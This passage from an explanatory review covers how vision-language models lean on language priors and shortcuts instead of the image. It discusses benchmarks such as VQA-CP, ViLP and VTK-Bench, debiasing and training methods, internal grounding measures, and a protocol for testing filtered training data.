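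The paper also tests a simple penalty similar to several published methods. During training, each question appears a second time with a random photograph, and the penalty lowers the probability the model assigns to the correct answer for that mismatched pair.

| Training | VQA-CP test | Held-out questions resembling the training set | VQA v2, after retraining on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38.8% | 64.7% | 59.9% |
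| With the penalty | 55.4% | 54.2% | 57.2% |

The penalty seems to bring a large improvement on VQA-CP, but accuracy on questions other than yes/no and number questions rose only from 44.0% to 44.2%. The penalty also lowered accuracy on familiar data by 10.5 points. Most researchers would have missed that loss, because they usually checked familiar data by retraining on VQA v2, where the answers are more balanced and the loss appears to be only 2.7 points. The paper recommends testing a single trained model on both kinds of data and focusing on questions that are hard to guess.

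### Shortcuts that use part of the image

VQA-CP changes only the link between a question's opening words and its answer. *Beyond Question-Based Biases* (2021) describes a search of VQA v2 for simple rules that predict answers from words in the question and objects in the picture. The search found about 1.12 million rules, of which only about 50,000 used words alone and about a million combined words with objects. For example, a question beginning "what sport" usually has the answer "tennis" if the picture contains a racket. A model that follows this rule uses the picture, but only to find the racket.

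In *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut*, Si, Meng and colleagues (2022) built test sets for nine kinds of cue, including keywords, objects and combinations of the two. They split VQA v2 at random, grouped the test questions that shared a cue, and kept those whose answers were rare within their group. The training data keeps its natural frequencies, so a method can't improve its score just by reversing them. They chose each model's settings using ordinary validation data.

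Under these conditions, Learned-Mixin+H, one of the methods that discount a question-only model's predictions, lost its advantage. It raised its base network's accuracy from 41.6% to 52.0% on VQA-CP v2, but lowered the average across the nine sets from 46.8% to 45.9%. RUBi, a similar method, lowered its own base network's average from 42.7% to 38.7%. LXMERT scored highest, at 53.7%. It had no special protection against shortcuts but had trained on a large collection of paired images and text.

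All the models did worse on the nine sets than on ordinary test questions, and Si and colleagues conclude that the models had learned all nine kinds of shortcut. Rare answers may also be harder because they have fewer training examples, so the gap may not come only from shortcuts.

### ViLP's unlikely pictures

*Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used image generators to make pictures that contradict common knowledge, which ordinary photographs rarely do. Its benchmark, ViLP, has 300 questions with three pictures each. One question states that a soccer ball is typically a sphere, then asks for the shape of the ball in the picture. The ball is a sphere in one picture, a cube in another and a ring in the third. As with VQA v2's pairs, a model that ignores the picture gets at most one of the three right.

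Without pictures, GPT-4o scored 92.3% on the 300 items with expected answers and 0% on the 600 with unexpected answers. With pictures, it scored 66.17% on those 600 items. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the study, scored 70.0%, and people scored 98.33%.

The opening statement is meant to mislead, but GPT-4o's score fell to 56.0% without it. Luo and colleagues suggest that the statement helped GPT-4o by showing which property the question was about. The statement did mislead a weaker model, LLaVA-1.5-13B, which scored 35.3% with it and 41.5% without it. Scores also depend on format, because ViLP accepts only one-word answers. LLaVA-OneVision-72B scored 1.7% because it broke that rule in 97% of its replies. It would have scored about 45% if its longer correct replies had counted.

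A wrong answer on ViLP could mean that the model read the image correctly but answered from expectation, or that it miscounted or misread a shape. Wang and colleagues, whose edited images include the three-legged peacock, separated these explanations by putting solved examples in the prompt, such as a five-legged dog with the answer "five". They left the weights unchanged, so if the model then answers correctly, it probably had the visual skill already.

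With 16 such examples, Qwen3-VL-235B's accuracy rose by 27.2 points on images that contradicted expectations and by 2.9 points on normal ones. Among models of about 30 billion parameters, accuracy on both kinds of image combined rose from 75.2% to 86.6% for Gemma 4 and from 44.1% to 74.5% for Qwen3.5. Many of the original errors therefore didn't come from an inability to see. The examples also show the model that odd animals are common in this test, which is a good reason to rely less on expectations. That may be why Qwen3-VL-32B got 7.0 points worse at counting the legs of normal animals while improving by 32.6 points on altered ones.

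### Training with Image-DPO

Luo and colleagues also developed Image-DPO, a training method that uses the same image comparison as mDPO, but with blurred, pixelated or edited pictures instead of crops. The model writes its own training questions and answers about pictures that image generators create or alter according to its instructions.

Image-DPO raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on ViLP's unexpected items from 29.7% to 34.2%. Accuracy on the expected items rose too, from 71.3% to 75.0%, so the model hadn't just learned to avoid the obvious answer. Ordinary DPO on data from the same process reached 31.3% on the unexpected items. It reached 31.0% when the researchers damaged its training images in the same ways as Image-DPO's, so seeing damaged images in training doesn't explain the improvement.

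The effect is small, though. The 4.5-point gain is 27 questions out of 600, and the lead over ordinary DPO is 17 questions. Cambrian-8B improved more, from 8.7% to 20.8%, but some of that gain may come from better formatting, because its answers broke the one-word rule on 62% of the questions before training.

### Misleading captions

A misleading-caption test pairs a picture with a false description and compares the model's accuracy with and without the description. Lee and Hwang used one to show that VIG training made models rely more on images. The test measures how much a model trusts the prompt's text, which is different from how much it trusts its general knowledge.

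*VTK-Bench* (Lu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested both at once using ViLP's pictures. In one item, the pictured drone has eight propellers, the text says six, and a typical drone has four. The model chooses among the three numbers, and its choice indicates which source it followed.

| Model | Picture | False text | Expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 79.7% | 2.1% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 69.9% | 1.8% | 28.3% |
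| Qwen3-VL-32B | 63.9% | 6.5% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 55.7% | 10.5% | 33.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 37.6% | 14.7% | 47.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 17.9% | 39.6% | 42.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.2% | 13.7% | 52.1% |

The larger Qwen3-VL models were rarely misled by the false text but still often gave the expected answer. So a model that is rarely misled by false captions may still rely heavily on its language prior.

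The last column probably overstates that reliance, because the expected answer is always option A. Lu and colleagues first checked that each model could answer the question about an ordinary picture and that it gave the expected answer without a picture, but option A was also the correct choice in both checks. A model that always chose A would pass them and then appear to rely on expectation every time. The checks also don't show whether the model can count eight propellers, so some of these errors may be failures of vision.

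*Seeing is Believing* describes another test of this kind, which drops the questions a model answers correctly without the image. On the remaining questions, Qwen2.5-VL scored 28.8% at 3 billion parameters and 54.9% at 72 billion, and the newer Qwen3-VL-8B scored 51.3%. Each model is scored on a different set of questions, so these scores are better for showing a broad trend than for ranking models.

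A model is sometimes right to follow a caption that contradicts the image. Suppose captions are correct 95% of the time, and one says that a banana is green. If green and yellow were equally likely beforehand, the caption makes green 19 times as likely as yellow. A blurred photograph that favours yellow by 10 to 1 leaves the odds at 19 to 10 for green, so the model should answer green. If the photograph is sharp and favours yellow by 1,000 to 1, the model should answer yellow. A fair test therefore needs clear pictures and a prompt that tells the model to answer from the picture.

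### The same images with different questions

*Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, a benchmark from June 2026, keeps the images and changes the questions. It has 540 images from 21 existing datasets, each with its original question and four new ones written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini wrote the "rewritten" variant from the original question, the "sub-questions" variant from simpler questions about the image, and the "chat" variant from the original question and the questions in a step-by-step chat. It wrote the "vision-grounded" variant from the image alone. The table shows accuracy with the image.

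| Model | Original | Chat | Sub-questions | Rewritten | Vision-grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.3% | 58.7% | 56.8% | 45.7% | 42.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 64.8% | 54.8% | 54.6% | 48.4% | 38.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.3% | 58.5% | 53.3% | 46.1% | 35.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 61.1% | 49.4% | 49.4% | 46.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.6% | 54.3% | 47.8% | 41.7% | 31.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 58.9% | 43.7% | 41.8% | 37.0% | 27.3% |
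| InternVL3.5-8B | 50.2% | 36.1% | 28.9% | 20.6% | 15.9% |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 39.8% | 37.6% | 31.3% | 23.3% | 15.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 8B | 47.2% | 35.9% | 29.8% | 18.7% | 13.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 4B | 45.7% | 34.6% | 29.8% | 16.5% | 12.6% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 49.8% | 29.1% | 22.6% | 19.1% | 10.0% |

Every model did worst on the vision-grounded questions. The paper attributes this to the text of these questions containing fewer clues to the answer, and reports that open models score only 10–16% on them. But Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, has the highest score, 42.0%.

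Models probably also score lower on the vision-grounded questions because those questions are harder. Without images, the six smaller open models scored between 1% and 9% on every variant, including the original questions. Qwen3.5-9B's text-only accuracy fell by 4.8 points, from 8.7% on the original questions to 3.9% on the vision-grounded ones, while its accuracy with images fell by 27.3 points. Losing answers available from the text alone can't account for most of that larger drop. Human reviewers also had to correct 42.8% of Gemini's answers to the new questions.

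Training on the new questions improved Qwen3.5-4B. The researchers ran GRPO separately on each variant, and accuracy on held-out questions of the same kind rose by 17 to 27 points. On 200 questions from other sources, the original model scored 40.9% and the trained versions scored between 48.6% and 58.4%. The version trained on rewritten questions scored highest, ahead of the one trained on vision-grounded questions. The paper reports no text-only accuracy after training and no model trained on the original questions, so it doesn't show that the new wording made the model rely more on images.

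### Attention and uncertainty as evidence

Researchers also look for signs of grounding inside a model, such as its attention weights, which determine how much each part of the input contributes at a given step. VIG training increased attention to the image, and when Wang and colleagues added solved examples to the prompt, attention moved from cues about the animal's identity to cues about its legs. Such a shift can support an explanation of why answers improved. But a model that uses only the date stamp in a photograph may also give the image a lot of attention, so the total amount of attention doesn't show whether the model used the relevant details.

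*Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding* instead compares a model's internal representations with and without the image, layer by layer. Differences in the later layers were related to how much the task needed the image. The pattern was reversed in Qwen2.5-VL-7B's earlier layers. An image can therefore change a model's internal state without helping it answer.

Another sign is how much the image reduces uncertainty over the answer options. For a model's probabilities $p$, this is

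$$H(p(\cdot \mid q)) - H(p(\cdot \mid x, q))$$

where $H$ is entropy, $q$ the question and $x$ the image. This can be misleading when the image contradicts a strong expectation. If a model gives "yellow" a probability of 0.9 without a photograph and 0.5 after seeing a blurred green banana, its uncertainty rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit, although it has used the photograph sensibly. A model can also become more certain of a wrong answer. Visual information gain avoids both problems by measuring the probability of the correct answer, but it requires an answer key and access to the model's probabilities.

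Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, measure how far each part of the input moves a model towards its text-only answer. If $p_{\mathrm{text}}$ is the model's distribution over the options given only the text, $p_S$ its distribution given a part $S$ of the input, and $p_\emptyset$ its distribution with the question and image both hidden, then

$$v(S) = \mathrm{KL}(p_{\mathrm{text}} \,\|\, p_\emptyset) - \mathrm{KL}(p_{\mathrm{text}} \,\|\, p_S)$$

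Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing credit, average the effect of each word and image region over many combinations of the others. A positive value means that the word or region pulls the model towards its text-only answer. The Language Prior Bias (LPB) score is high when the words pull towards that answer and the image doesn't pull away from it.

On true/false statements about pictures that defy common sense, models were right 96% of the time in the tenth of cases with the lowest LPB and 15% in the tenth with the highest. But common sense suggests the wrong answer on this test, and there are only two options, so a model that moves away from that answer usually moves towards the right one. LPB was a much weaker guide on ordinary yes/no questions from VQA v2, where it was higher for a wrong answer from Qwen3-VL-8B than for a right one 64% of the time (chance is 50%). Mesa-Cucalon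 and colleagues acknowledge that a high LPB can be appropriate when the text is enough to answer the question.

They also fine-tuned eight models with a penalty on LPB and compared them with controls trained the same way without the penalty. The penalty raised average accuracy on the true/false test by 4.5 points. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, however, it lowered LPB from −0.03 to −0.52 while accuracy fell slightly, from 62.6% to 62.2%. An internal measure such as LPB can therefore improve substantially without the model's answers becoming more accurate.

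### A protocol for judging a filtered model

A test of whether filtering made a model rely more on images needs five parts:

1. **A random control.** Train the same starting model on the filtered data and on a random subset of the same size, with identical settings and several runs of each.
2. **Accuracy with and without images.** Test both trained models and the starting model on questions that the filter hasn't selected, and tell the models to guess instead of refusing.
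3. **Changed images.** Use matched pictures that agree with and contradict expectations, shuffle the options, and count expected wrong answers separately from other errors.
4. **An unseen dataset.** Choose one from a different source, and don't use it to set the filter or the training settings.
5. **Text-only skills.** Check knowledge and reasoning on ordinary language tests, since a filter may discard examples that teach them.

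The best evidence for the filter would be a model trained on filtered data that beats the random control on images that contradict expectations, does no worse on normal images, and keeps its advantage on the unseen dataset. If the filtered model leads only on ordinary benchmarks, the filter may have just selected harder or cleaner questions. If its text-only accuracy rises on the unseen dataset but its accuracy with images does not, that would suggest it has learned a new shortcut.

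Small differences between models' scores can arise by chance. On a test of 600 questions, sampling error alone can move a score near 50% by about 4 points in either direction. Comparing the models question by question reduces this error, and repeating the training shows how much scores vary from run to run.
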